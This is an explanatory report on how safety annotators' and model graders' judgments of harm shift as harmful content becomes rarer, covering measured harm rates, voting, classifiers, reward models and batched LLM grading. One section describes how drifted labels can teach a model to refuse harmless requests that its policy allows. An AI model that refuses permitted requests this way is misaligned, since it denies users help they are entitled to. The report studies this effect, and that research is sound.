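If older people's judgments shift less because they tend to repeat their earlier answers, that steadiness doesn't make them better judges. An annotator who tends to repeat herself would resist the widening of "harmful", but when most replies are harmless, she would also be more likely to label a harmful one "not harmful" and so miss more of the cases her employer most wants her to find.

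People of the same age also differ. In the study of women's bodies, differences between women accounted for about a third of the variation that the model's main factors left unexplained. Some of this probably reflects how strict each woman was from the start rather than how far she shifted. Questionnaires about eating disorders, body shape and psychological symptoms didn't predict who shifted most. The researchers tested each woman only once, so they couldn't tell whether a large shift reflected a lasting trait or a passing mood. A developer would need to know this before trying to hire only steady annotators.

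### One mechanism or several

Albrecht and Spektor offer two explanations for the mixed results. The shift may come from a general mechanism that people's existing beliefs about a category can strengthen or weaken. Or it may depend entirely on how people have learned the category, in which case some kinds of judgment don't show it at all. These explanations are hard to tell apart, because a general effect that strong beliefs have almost cancelled looks the same as no effect.

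Albrecht and Spektor present their neural network as a reason to doubt a general mechanism. The network failed to widen the rare category when sorting plain numbers, but this doesn't show whether people widen it for some topics and not others, so it doesn't help to choose between the readings. Albrecht and Spektor also write that most studies reduce the prevalence of the desirable category, leaving it open whether the effect depends on what people find desirable. They overlook threatening faces and unethical proposals, which are undesirable and became rare in the original experiments. Harmful replies are also undesirable, so making them rare is the same kind of case.

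A better test would keep the subject the same and change only how firmly people hold the category. The feedback experiments by Lyu, Levari and colleagues came close. People widened the category of rounded shapes only if they hadn't already learned its boundary from feedback. The shapes were the same either way, so the difference came from what people had learned. This favours the first reading, as does the range of unrelated subjects in which researchers have found the shift. The main exceptions, men's judgments of overweight bodies and students' judgments of anger, are too uncertain to show that the shift is absent from whole subjects.

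The evidence for a general mechanism would be stronger if more of it came from independent groups. Levari or Devine worked on the studies of threat, ethics, news stories and bodies. Other researchers found a small shift in the study of mental illness and none in the experiments on anger. Even the dot result is open to question, because a researcher reported on FORRT that an online replication had failed. Social and moral judgments probably do shift, but the effect may be smaller than the best-known examples suggest.

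### What is different about harm

None of these experiments asked people to judge toxic, hateful or unsafe text, so any claim about how they would judge it is an inference.

Harm has several dimensions, whereas the dots varied only from purple to blue. A reply about car theft can be worrying because of how much detail it gives, how serious the crime is or what the user seems to want. If an annotator combines these into one overall impression, her judgments should shift much as they would for a single dimension. If she checks each one separately, the shift may be weaker, because whether a reply names a specific tool doesn't depend on what the last fifty replies contained. But several dimensions also give her more reasons to flag a reply. When detailed instructions become rare, she might start to flag replies for their tone, which would widen the category in a way that none of these experiments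 measured.

Strong prior views should keep judgments of clear cases stable, though those hardly shift anyway, and may do less for borderline cases. Most people have views about research ethics, but students still became stricter about ambiguous proposals. Men's idea of muscularity also shifted, even though their culture idealises the trait. The body-size study suggests otherwise, because the women in it presumably had firm views about their own bodies and were no more likely to start calling themselves overweight after seeing hundreds of thin ones. But each woman judged her own body only once before the task and once after, so a small shift would have been hard to detect.

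If McDonagh and Sweeny are right about why the bias towards anger persists, an annotator who believes that misses are worse than false alarms could keep a steady criterion. She would flag too much from her first day and continue at about the same rate, so her labels would be consistent over time even though many of them would be wrong.

Written rules probably weaken the shift when they leave annotators little to interpret. Annotators can apply a ban on naming a particular chemical with little comparison to other replies, but under a ban on "highly actionable" guidance, an annotator who now sees mostly vague replies may find a moderately detailed one actionable. The people in these experiments had no such rules. Speerforck and colleagues note that clinicians, who work with formal diagnoses, might respond differently from the students in their study. Professionals who examined blood cells did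 shift less than novices, but this was the conservative shift that feedback produces, not a widening of the category.

Time and stakes also matter. In Dolan's *New research suggests a basic cognitive mechanism underlies the normalization* (2022), Devine says that the experiments require rapid decisions one after another, whereas outside the laboratory prevalence changes slowly and judgments can have serious consequences. An annotator's job falls between the two, because she makes many judgments in a row but has time to reread a reply or consult the policy, and the mix of replies may take months to change.

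## What happens in a safety rating queue as harmful content declines

The prevalence of harmful replies in a safety rating queue depends on how often the model produces them and how the developer selects replies for rating, whereas in the experiments researchers lowered prevalence on a schedule. In a queue, it can decline slowly for months, then jump in a day when someone adds a new batch of items.

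### How rare harmful content is

An annotator who read a random sample of traffic would find almost nothing to flag. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thinking and 0.01% contain signs of psychosis or mania. At 57 seconds per message, the pace of the students in Ferrao and colleagues' study, she would read about 500 messages in an eight-hour day. She would see signs of suicidal thinking about once every four working days, and signs of psychosis or mania about once every 20. Bad replies would be rarer still, since the model handles most of these messages acceptably.

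Developers therefore choose which conversations to test. OpenAI uses ones that are especially likely to produce a bad reply, so the failure rate starts high and falls as the company improves the model. This table gives the share of replies that OpenAI's automated graders judged to fall short of the company's standard on three sets of these conversations.

| Test conversations | Earlier version of GPT-5 | Newer version of GPT-5 |
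|---|---|---|
| Mental health emergencies | 73% | 8% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% | 9% |
| Emotional reliance on AI | 50% | 3% |

The fall from 50% to 3% is close to the dot experiments' fall from 50% to 6%. A rater who agreed with the graders, and who rated all of one version's replies to these conversations before the other's, would have seen prevalence drop about as sharply as those students did. The clinicians who rated over 1,800 replies for OpenAI saw a smaller change. They compared the new model with older ones, and it gave 39% to 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time about whether a reply was desirable, so many replies must have been borderline.

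High failure rates come back when the developer replaces the test. OpenAI built its new mental health and emotional reliance tests around cases its existing models still got wrong (*Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*). An annotator who works through several such replacements would see prevalence jump with each new set and then fall. Levari and colleagues found that people narrow a category when its instances become common, so she might be most lenient some way into a new set and strictest just before the next one arrives.

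### What filters leave for people to judge

Many developers use classifiers to handle obvious cases before people see them. This can raise or lower the prevalence of harmful content in the queue people review, as a hypothetical batch of 10,000 replies shows.

| Replies left in the queue | Clearly harmless | Borderline, harmless | Borderline, harmful | Clearly harmful | Prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
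| All replies | 9,000 | 700 | 100 | 200 | 3% |
| Without the clearly harmful ones | 9,000 | 700 | 100 | 0 | 1% |
| Without any clear cases | 0 | 700 | 100 | 0 | 12.5% |

Prevalence fell by two-thirds and then rose twelvefold, even though the model's behavior did not change. In the last row, every remaining reply is also a borderline item.

Social media companies have described this kind of sorting in more detail than AI developers have. Meta says that most posts clearly do or don't violate its policies, and that people review the ones that are harder to judge. According to Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes*, Meta also uses language models to remove posts from review queues when it is highly confident they are harmless, which raises the prevalence of harmful posts among the rest. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is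 too fast* reports that language models replaced about half of Meta's requests for human moderation in 2025, and that the company planned to pass 90% for some types of content by the end of 2026. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) says the company will keep people for the most sensitive and difficult areas.

Meta ranks posts by severity, how fast they are spreading and how likely they are to break the rules. If a reviewer worked down such a list without new posts arriving at the top, violations would become rarer and milder over her shift, much as they did for the students in the laboratory. The effect would be weaker in a queue that refills all day.

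A detector that selects suspicious messages for review raises the prevalence of harmful content in the queue but doesn't hold it steady. Suppose a detector flags 90% of messages that show suicidal thinking and 0.5% of those that don't. If 0.05% of all messages show suicidal thinking, about 8% of flagged messages do. If the true rate halves, the share among flagged messages drops to about 4%, so reviewers would still see a decline.

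The prevalence of harmful content in the queue is steadier if the developer sends people the items a classifier is least sure about. When a well-calibrated classifier gives a reply a 50% chance of being harmful, about half of such replies are harmful, however clean the traffic has become. Google Research (2025) published a method that selects items near the classifier's decision boundary. According to a summary by joejoe1313 (2025), *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels*, the method replaced about 100,000 crowdsourced labels with 250 to 450 expert ones. Because harmful items would not be rare in their queue, these experts would have little reason to widen the category, but they would also see few clear cases to compare with the doubtful ones.

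### When the worst replies disappear first

A filter that removes the most severe replies also narrows the range of severity that annotators see. In the worked example for range-frequency theory, with equal weight on position and rank, a drop in prevalence to 6% moved the annotator's boundary from severity 50 to 34.7. If a filter then removes every reply above severity 75, prevalence falls to 3.1%, the range shrinks from 0–100 to 0–75, and the boundary moves to 30.6. Most of this further shift comes from the narrower range, since the fall in prevalence alone would have moved the boundary only to 34.0.

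Levari and colleagues made severe items rare but left a few in. Range-frequency theory therefore predicts that people's standards would shift further in a queue whose worst replies have disappeared than they did in those experiments. The evidence for this is indirect. In Levari's 2022 work, making the rare items more extreme reduced the widening, so removing the most extreme items might increase it. The sequential model predicts little extra shift, because the average severity of recent replies falls only from 28 to 26.

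Annotators' memory of earlier content could matter a great deal. An annotator who spent last year reading working instructions for explosives still knows what a severe reply looks like and may go on judging by it. Someone hired after the filter was added has never seen one. The two might label the same borderline reply differently even though neither one's judgment has drifted.

### What annotators know

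Raters' training varies widely. Developers use crowdsourcing platforms for tasks such as labelling conversations about crises, and according to *Locating Risk* (2025), these platforms give workers minimal context and little or no training. PPC Land's *Meta's secret weapon against content chaos*, by contrast, describes expert content reviewers who train for about two months.

Developers pay for labels because they don't already have the answers, so they can't give annotators feedback on most of them. The experiments predict that, without feedback, annotators judging single items will either widen their category of harm or show no reliable shift, while annotators who have to search for harmful content will miss more of it. They also predict that if a supervisor corrected every label, annotators would apply a stricter criterion for calling something harmful and miss more harmful content.

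Many queues contain gold items, which give annotators feedback on a small share of their work. An annotator who learns from this feedback will respond to the mix of answers among the gold items, which can differ from the mix in the queue. If harmful replies are as rare among the gold items as elsewhere, most of her corrections will be for false alarms, and she should become more reluctant to label replies harmful. A gold set balanced between harmful and harmless replies should weaken this effect, and a field experiment on blood cells, covered later, supports this.

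Checks on annotators' effort can act as feedback too. In the image safety study in *Whose View of Safety?* (2025), researchers flagged raters for manual review if they chose "Not harmful" very often, since someone who clicks it every time can pass the other checks. This rule helps catch careless raters when harmful images are common, but as those images become rare, careful raters will also choose "Not harmful" nearly every time. Raters who know about such a rule have a reason to find more harm than is there. Even if they don't know about it, the rule could still shift the labels by flagging the most lenient raters, unless the manual review clears them.

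People who know that a target is rare tend to miss more of it. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) reanalysed data from students whom Trueblood and colleagues had told how common blast cells were. When blast cells made up 10% of the total, the students missed 51.1% of them. Taking the majority answer of seven people raised the miss rate further, because voting amplifies a mistake that more than half of the voters make. Annotators who have read that only one message in 2,000 shows suicidal thinking might become similarly reluctant to say "yes". But the students who judged dots widened their category despite an accurate forecast, and annotators judging harm may behave more like them.

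The reviewers PPC Land describes produce several hundred labels a week, so they would need much of a week to make the 240 judgments that students made in a single visit for the ethics task. This slower pace should weaken the shift if earlier items lose their influence with time, but not if annotators carry a standard over from day to day. Long experience of how rare harm is could also lead annotators to miss more harmful items, as it seems to have done for radiologists at work.

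Some annotators answer on a scale instead of saying yes or no. In *Directed Social Regard* (2026), four part-time workers spent eight weeks judging how online texts portray people, using sliders that included one from harmful to helpful. Range-frequency theory predicts that annotators will rate the same item as more harmful when harmful items become rare, while response monitoring predicts that their ratings will stay the same. An annotator quoted in *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) described an effect similar to the range-frequency prediction, tending to score texts as less subjective than they otherwise might have after a run of highly subjective ones. By the same contrast, a run of harmless replies would make the next one seem worse. This is one person's impression, but it suggests that using a scale doesn't prevent judgments from shifting.

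Together, the experiments suggest that crowdworkers are most likely to widen their definition of harm if they get little training, apply a vague rule and never hear whether they were right. Misses are more likely among experienced reviewers who know that harm is very rare and have to find one dangerous passage in a long reply.

### Evidence from people who label text

No published experiment appears to have made harmful content rarer for safety annotators and tracked what happened to their labels. Applying prevalence-induced concept change to safety queues is therefore an inference from other tasks. Epping and colleagues come closest. They list content policy violations among the rare events that companies pay people to find, but their participants judged cells.

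*HateDay* (2024) could provide a rough test of whether annotators' standards drift. Its 36 annotators each practised on 100 posts from hate-speech datasets and then labelled 20,000 random tweets. Hate is presumably much rarer in random tweets than in those datasets, so its prevalence would have dropped right after the training. If the annotators then widened the category, they should have labelled similar tweets "hateful" more often late in the job than early on. All three annotators for a language or country agreed on 93.4% of tweets, but this doesn't rule out drift, because most random tweets are easy to judge and annotators whose standards shift in the same way would still agree.

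Other studies show that annotators' labels depend on what came before, even when prevalence stays the same. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2017), in *Sequence Effects in Crowdsourced Annotations*, predicted each label from the worker's previous label and an expert's answer for the current item. When competent workers judged which of two events came first, the odds of giving an answer were 43% lower if they had just given the same answer. When they judged whether one sentence followed from another, the odds were 16% lower. Workers scoring translations instead moved towards their previous score. A translation scored 0.18 standard deviations lower after a bad one than after a good one, and this effect weakened over the 100 sentences in a task.

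If harm judgments behave like the first two tasks, a long run of "not harmful" answers should make the next "harmful" more likely, which would widen the category. The same run should make "harmful" less likely if the judgments behave like translation scores. Mathur and colleagues can't determine which applies, partly because their method combines the effect of the previous item with that of the previous answer. Wilson's sequential model separates the two effects and finds that they have opposite signs, so a small combined effect could result from two large ones that mostly cancel.

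In *Order Effects in Annotation Tasks*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2024) studied hate speech directly. They analysed 44,550 labels from 908 people, who each judged up to 50 tweets in an initially random order. The 50th tweet was 2.8 percentage points less likely than the first to be labelled "hate speech" and 4.5 points less likely to be labelled "offensive". They suspect the cause is fatigue or boredom.

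The p-value (below 0.001) overstates the evidence for this result. Everyone who judged a given tweet saw it in the same position, so the later positions may have contained milder tweets. Beck and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, but their standard error for hate speech, 0.00015 per position, is about what you would get by treating all 44,550 labels as independent. Those labels covered only 3,000 tweets, about 15 labels each. If the share of people who found a tweet hateful typically varied by 25 percentage points from one tweet to another, the standard error would be about 0.00034. The slope of −0.00057 would then be less than two standard errors from zero, and chance could explain it.

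People also disagree with their own earlier labels. Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*, had 22 people label 96 texts as hateful or not, then label them again two to eight weeks later. The annotators gave the same answer 74.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.49), with individual rates ranging from 20% to 91.6%. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, found a nearly identical rate of 74.4% for offensive language after two weeks, although they had picked texts on which earlier annotators disagreed.

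When a quarter of labels change, most of the changes may be noise. If an annotator relabels 100 texts and changes 13 from "not hateful" to "hateful" and 12 the other way, her standard has hardly moved. If she changes 22 one way and 3 the other, her standard has shifted, yet in both cases her new labels match 75% of her old ones. The figures from these two studies are therefore evidence that individual labels are unstable, but not that anyone became stricter or more lenient.

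*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) reports the direction in which repeated labels changed. Two annotators marked examples of antithesis in research papers, labelling some "annoying", and each judged 80 items twice without being told. One kept 61 of the 80 labels, and the changes included three to "annoying" and four from it. The other kept 67, and the changes included two to "annoying" and none from it. By this measure, neither had clearly drifted. But the second annotator's rate of "annoying" labels for one group of papers rose from 5.6% to 10.0% between two batches labelled on different days, while staying flat within each batch. A real shift of that size would affect only three or four items in 80, so the repeats don't rule it out. The researchers had also analysed the first batch before the annotators labelled the second, so any annotator who knew the results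 could have been influenced by them.

Developers' standards can shift too. When they grade a model's output, they often work out what they want as they go, which is known as criteria drift. They add a criterion when they see a new kind of mistake, or relax one that the model keeps breaking in minor ways. Criteria drift can begin after a handful of outputs, even if prevalence stays the same. It probably affects the people who write a safety policy more than those who apply it, since annotators can't change the rules. But an annotator can still reinterpret a phrase like "highly actionable" to fit the replies she is getting.

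### Fatigue, learning and changed rules

Even if an annotator's labels shift while harmful content declines, the decline may not be the cause.

Some people simply get tired. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) plots the accuracy of 18 people who each named the objects in 200 pictures. One was nearly perfect for about 120 pictures and then got much worse. Another improved at first, stayed accurate for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. The researchers picked these cases for their clear patterns, so the cases show that such changes happen but not how often they do. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes auditing preference labels for changes in the rater's condition during the work.

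If Beck and colleagues are right, fatigue makes people label fewer things hateful, while a widening category makes them label more. The two effects could cancel out, so an annotator who labels a steady share of replies harmful through a long shift may have become both less attentive and stricter about borderline replies. Fatigue should lift after a night's sleep and appear whatever the mix of replies.

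Annotators also learn as they work. Those who labelled posts for *Hate Speech Dataset from a White Supremacy Forum* (2018) needed less and less context to recognise hate speech. Someone who has learned a forum's slang will flag posts she used to miss, so her flagging rate rises for a good reason. *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026) describes looking for this by having people label the same texts before and after a project. A change between the two rounds could still come from what they read in between. But if harmful posts become common again, a category that widened because they were rare should narrow, while learning shouldn't reverse.

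Faster labeling is a poor sign of carelessness. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026), the typical time three annotators took per tweet fell from about 20 seconds in training to under 9 seconds by the sixth batch, and they gave longer runs of the same label. But they worked just as fast on the tweets they agreed about as on those they disagreed about.

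Policies and tools also change. The workers in *Directed Social Regard* met with researchers to refine their definitions, so a shift in their scores might reflect a better definition. *When Rubrics Backfire* reports that minor changes to the instructions for language-model judges cut their accuracy on some material by up to 27.9%, while their benchmark scores held steady. People may be less sensitive to wording, but they do respond to layout. In earlier work, Beck and colleagues found that putting two questions on separate screens instead of one changed the rates of "hate speech" and "offensive" labels by five to seven points. That is more than the whole order effect they later reported using data from *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), which compared five ways of asking about the same tweets.

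Staff turnover can shift a team's average rating even if no annotator's judgment changes. When a third annotator joined the team in *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), the newcomer found stigma in 66.7% of items, compared with 30.0% and 24.7% for the other two. The team's average would have risen from 27% to 40% when the newcomer started. The set of items was small, but a developer who looked only at the team's total could easily mistake such a jump for drift or a change in the content.

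According to Particle News' *Meta reports 90% drop in enforcement mistakes*, Meta's measured prevalence of nudity and of violent content rose on both Facebook and Instagram, and the company attributed the rise to reviewer training and workflow changes.

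## What shifted labels do to harm rates and trained models

A harm rate depends on how people label content as well as on the content itself, so Meta could cite its reviewers as the cause of a rise in measured harm. The same labels are also used to train models, so a change in annotators' standards can change how a model behaves.

### Measured harm rates

The share of replies that annotators flag as harmful is

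flagged share = pH + (1 − p)F

where p is the true prevalence, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate. The first term counts the harmful replies that annotators catch, and the second counts the harmless ones they flag by mistake.

Suppose annotators flag 90% of harmful replies (H = 0.90) and 10% of harmless ones (F = 0.10). When half of the replies are harmful, they flag 0.45 + 0.05, or 50%, which happens to match the true rate. The developer then improves the model until only 6% of its replies are harmful. Annotators who keep the same standard now flag 0.054 + 0.094, or 14.8%. That is more than twice the true rate, because there are now many more harmless replies to flag by mistake.

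If the annotators' category has also widened, so that H is 0.95 and F is 0.20, they flag 24.5% of replies. In every 1,000 replies, they catch three more harmful ones than before and flag 94 more harmless ones. The table also includes the opposite case, in which annotators become conservative.

| Annotators' standard | True prevalence | H | F | Flagged share | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
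| Original | 50% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 50% | 90% |
| Original | 6% | 0.90 | 0.10 | 14.8% | 36% |
| Wider | 6% | 0.95 | 0.20 | 24.5% | 23% |
| Narrower | 6% | 0.60 | 0.01 | 4.5% | 79% |

Harmful replies actually became 88% rarer. The developer would measure a fall of 70% with the original standard, 51% with the wider one and 91% with the narrower one. The narrower standard overstates the improvement, and annotators using it miss 24 of the 60 harmful replies in every 1,000. It is close to the standard that minimises total errors at this prevalence, so annotators who get accurate feedback on every label could plausibly end up near it. With a milder shift, to H = 0.80 and F = 0.05, annotators would flag 9.5% of replies. The measured fall would then be larger than with the original standard, but still smaller than the actual fall.

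When harm is rare, the flagged share depends mainly on false alarms. At a prevalence of 6%, a one-point rise in F adds 0.94 points to the flagged share, while a one-point rise in H adds only 0.06. A widening category can therefore hide a fall in the true rate of harm. If the true rate halved from 6% to 3% while annotators moved from the original standard to the wider one, the flagged share would rise from 14.8% to about 22%.

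A developer who knows H and F can work backwards to the true prevalence:

p = (flagged share − F) / (H − F)

But this only works if the error rates are up to date. Someone who applied the original H and F to the flagged share of 24.5% would estimate a prevalence of 18%, three times the true figure.

The share of flags that are correct matters to anyone who acts on individual flags, for example by suspending a user. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring of language models, reports this share at a chosen base rate, because a monitor's flags look more reliable on a test set with many harmful cases than they would be in use.

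Errors in the two directions can also cancel out. In *Two Wrongs, No Right*, Kotte (2026) had three small language models label 500 tweets, 43% of which were hate speech according to the reference labels. Mistral flagged 60% of the harmless tweets and estimated that 75% of the total were hateful. Zephyr estimated exactly 43%, although it missed 32% of the hateful tweets and flagged 24% of the harmless ones. If the share of hateful tweets fell to 5% and Zephyr's error rates stayed the same, its estimate under the formula would be 26%. A measured rate that matched the true rate last year may therefore not match it this year, even if the standard hasn't moved.

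### Why voting keeps a shared bias

Developers often collect several labels for each reply and take the majority. This helps when annotators make different mistakes. If seven people each independently missed 30% of harmful replies, a majority vote would miss about 13%. A majority vote helps much less when all seven err in the same direction.

Epping and colleagues reanalysed judgments of blast cells by 57 students, who leaned strongly towards answering "no". At 10% prevalence the students missed just over half of the blast cells, and majority votes missed even more. To simulate these votes, the researchers randomly drew seven judgments of each image, took the majority answer and repeated this 100 times. The students had practised with feedback but got none in the main part of the experiment. One group judged two blocks of 80 images at 50% prevalence, then twelve blocks at 10%.

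Three voters are enough to show why voting made the misses more common. If each is right with probability q, the majority is right with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q)

which is smaller than q whenever q is below 0.5. With seven voters and q = 0.489, the miss rate would rise from 51.1% to about 52.4% if every image were equally hard. So voting does little extra damage here, but the six additional opinions are wasted. In a group that saw 90% blast cells, people raised false alarms on more than half of the normal cells, and voting made that error more common too. At prevalences of 25%, 50% and 75%, where most individual answers were right, voting reduced both kinds of error.

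These students knew the prevalence and erred towards misses, so their results apply only by analogy to annotators who widen a category. The arithmetic of voting is the same in both directions, and for borderline items voting can make the shift larger. An annotator flags the severity-4.5 reply 32% of the time under her old standard and 68% under her new one. If seven annotators shift in the same way, the chance that the majority flags it rises from 15% to 85%. Voting makes the label more consistent within each period, which increases the change between periods.

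This depends on the annotators shifting together. If only one in seven drifted, the other six would usually outvote her. People who share a rating queue see the same decline in harmful replies, which gives them a common reason to shift, but the experiments also found that some people shift much further than others.

### What a classifier learns from two standards

A classifier trained on harm labels learns to estimate the chance that an annotator would call a text harmful. It usually has no information about when annotators made each label. If they labelled half of the training examples before their standard shifted and half afterwards, the classifier learns a blend of the two standards. More labels in the same proportions make its estimate of that blend more precise but don't bring it closer to either standard.

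Pooling labels from both periods gives the later standard the most weight on mild replies, where it does the most damage. Suppose a developer pools equal numbers of labels from a period with 50% prevalence and a later one with 6%. The later period supplies 94 replies from the milder half of the range for every 50 from the earlier one, so about 65% of the labels on mild replies reflect the wider category. For the reply of severity 4.5, the pooled chance of a "harmful" label is then 0.35 × 32% + 0.65 × 68%, or about 55%. A classifier that flags anything above 50% would flag it. The later period supplies few of the labels on the most severe replies, but annotators label those the same way in both periods.

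The two batches of replies also come from different versions of the model. If the newer version adds more warnings, for instance, the classifier could learn to treat warnings as a sign of harm, because borderline replies with warnings were more often labelled harmful. Nobody appears to have tested this for labels that drifted as harm became rare.

There is evidence that networks learn systematic bias from their labels. In a later experiment by Epping and colleagues, image classifiers trained on labels that missed 28% of blast cells missed 24% of blast cells.

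A fall in prevalence can also affect a classifier trained on perfectly consistent labels, because its confidence scores and thresholds were set for a different mix of content. Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem (2026), in *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets*, isolated this effect by resampling labelled test sets, including one of hate speech, so that only the frequency of each class changed. For the decision models they tested, these changes mattered less than existing errors in the models' confidence scores. Recalibrating on labelled data reduced those errors far more than a correction that used no labels. If a developer's annotators have drifted, however, recalibrating on their recent labels would fit the classifier more closely to the widened category.

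### How harmless requests come to be refused

Drift should affect preference labels less, because annotators compare two replies to the same prompt. If both replies seem worse than they would have last year, their order stays the same. But when one reply is a refusal, the line between harmful and harmless matters again, because annotators have to decide whether the other reply is harmful enough to make refusing better.

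Suppose an annotator prefers a helpful answer to a refusal unless she considers the answer harmful. Asked to compare a refusal with the answer of severity 4.5, she chooses the answer 68% of the time under her old standard and 32% of the time under her new one. A common type of reward model assumes that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the scores it gives the two replies. Trained on the old labels, it would learn to score the answer 0.75 above the refusal. Trained on the new ones, it would learn to score it 0.75 below, and a model trained to earn high scores would learn to refuse. With equal numbers of old and new comparisons, the scores would be the same and the model would get no guidance either way.

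The policy allows the user's request in this example. If the request resembles the question about how car thieves work, the model has learned to withhold a general overview that the policy's writers meant it to give. The model can also learn to refuse other requests, because the reward model generalises from features of the replies it has seen and may give replies low scores for discussing crime rather than for their level of detail. A classifier that blocks replies would cause the same refusals more directly. If annotators applied the wider standard in the table above, three-quarters of the classifier's training examples labelled "harmful" in the later period would be harmless.

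Conservative annotators would cause the opposite problem, because under their narrower standard 40% of the harmful replies would enter the training data as examples of acceptable behaviour.

In theory, widening could also reinforce itself. If the developer trains the model to avoid everything annotators flag, borderline replies will also disappear from the next rating queue, and range-frequency theory predicts that annotators will then begin to flag even milder replies. This loop would stop if the policy's writers noticed the refusals and corrected the labels.

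### Whether a model grader shows the same shift

Replacing annotators with a model would avoid fatigue and boredom, but the model may still misjudge rare items. The most direct test of whether a learning system widens a rare category is a small network that Albrecht and Spektor trained on a changing mix of numbers. The network seemed to narrow the category instead, recognising only 61% of the rare items. Changing its size, memory length and training time made no qualitative difference.

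The published counts leave some doubt about whether the network narrowed the rare category. A tenth of the 999 test items were meant to be rare, but the results list 161 rare items. The program probably assigned labels at random, with probabilities that followed an S-shaped curve, so about 60 items just below the middle of the range were labelled rare by chance. A network that kept its boundary in the middle would miss those items and recognise only about 60% of the rare ones. About 93% of the items it called rare would be rare. The reported figure is 99%, so the tested network may have become slightly conservative. If so, the experiment shows that the network didn't widen the rare category, but is weak evidence that it narrowed it.

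Either way, the network tells us little about language models used as graders. It had a single recurrent unit and learned its categories from 1,000 labelled numbers. A language model has already learned what people call harmful from a vast amount of text, and its weights normally stay fixed while it grades. If it reads each reply in a separate prompt, it can't see the other replies, so the number of harmful ones among them can't affect its verdict. Albrecht and Spektor accept that more complex systems might behave differently.

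Developers often put many items into one prompt or conversation to save money, but the order of the items can then affect a model's judgments. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI Can Be Cognitively Biased*, asked four models to score how relevant documents were to a search query. The models generally scored the same documents lower after highly relevant ones than after irrelevant ones, although the largest Llama model did the opposite in the longest batches. The usual pattern resembles the contrast effect in human judgment, and in a harm queue it would make borderline replies look worse after a run of harmless ones.

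Li and Ding (2026), in *Trustworthy Method Comparison with AI Judges*, found a similar effect when three commercial models accepted or rejected 30 research proposals in 200 random orders. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 73.0% of proposals that came straight after a rejection and 66.6% of those straight after an acceptance. Up to about half of this gap could arise without bias, because each proposal appeared only once per batch, so the proposals remaining after a weak one were stronger on average. But the effect remained in all three models after statistically controlling for each proposal's quality.

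Other experiments found that models tend to repeat their previous answers. In *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), twelve models judged code, forum comments and meals after a conversation in which 90% of the previous answers had been "yes" or 90% had been "no". On average, models were about five percentage points more likely to give the answer that was more common in the conversation, and the effect was about twice as large for items on which a model was already inconsistent. Five previous answers had as much influence as fifty. For forum comments, models judged whether each comment was appropriate, so a run of harmless comments would make them more likely to approve the next one. This is the opposite of prevalence-induced concept change, in which the category of harm widens as harmful comments become rarer. However, the result for comments was small and only borderline significant.

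These findings are easier to reconcile if earlier items and earlier answers have separate effects, as they do in Wilson's sequential model of human judgment. Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the two effects separately in *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*. They showed models three past cases before a borderline request, such as a refund for a computer game. Changing the recorded decisions from "deny" to "approve", with the facts unchanged, raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 42 points. When the cases came without decisions, its approval rate was 26 points lower after cases whose facts supported approval than after cases whose facts supported denial.

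Whether the past decisions or the facts of the past cases had the larger effect depended on how closely those cases resembled the request. The 42-point effect came from near-copies. In a separate run, using cases copied from a different request under the same policy reduced the effect of the decisions from 43 points to 9, while the effect of the facts was still 22 points. Replies in an ordinary rating queue are rarely near-copies, so contrast might outweigh repetition and widen the category. This is a guess based on refund requests, though, and the models were reading recorded decisions, not their own previous verdicts.

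### Batches of harmful and harmless text

The best evidence on harm judgments comes from *Judged in Company* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026), in which five open-weight models graded 2,000 social-media comments for harm, both alone and in random batches of 25. Moving the comments to different batches changed 13% to 16% of the decisions, compared with about 4% to 7% for trivial changes such as rewording the instructions. The share of comments the models flagged sometimes changed a great deal, although their ability to rank comments by harm hardly changed.

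| Model | Flagged when graded alone | Flagged in batches of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 60% |
| Gemma-4 | 49% | 31% |
| Granite | 59% | 43% |
| GLM-4 | 48% | 48% |

A developer who switched Gemma-4 from labeling comments one at a time to labeling them in batches would see the harm rate fall by more than a third with no change in the comments. Across harm judgments and the marking of short answers, more than half of the changed decisions remained even after majority votes over nine orderings of the same batch. Xie and Alanwar recommend grading ambiguous items one per prompt. For star ratings of reviews, batching changed only 3% to 4% of decisions, presumably because few reviews were borderline.

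Their batches were random, so they show that the other items in a batch affect judgments, but not what happens when harm becomes rare. Hida, Ribeiro and Hida (2026), in *Class Imbalance and Batch Effects in LLM-Based Screening for Systematic Reviews*, come closer to testing prevalence. Two models decided which studies belonged in each of five literature reviews, reading the studies one at a time or in batches of 20. In the four reviews where 3% to 17% of studies were relevant, batching raised the share that Llama 3.3 included by 3.5 to 10.5 percentage points. In the fifth, where 53% were relevant, batching lowered that share by 25 points. This resembles people's tendency to widen a rare category and narrow a common one. But only one review had a high prevalence, the reviews differed in subject, and batching did not move GPT-5-mini in a consistent direction across the four low-prevalence reviews.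 Telling the models the true prevalence made little difference.

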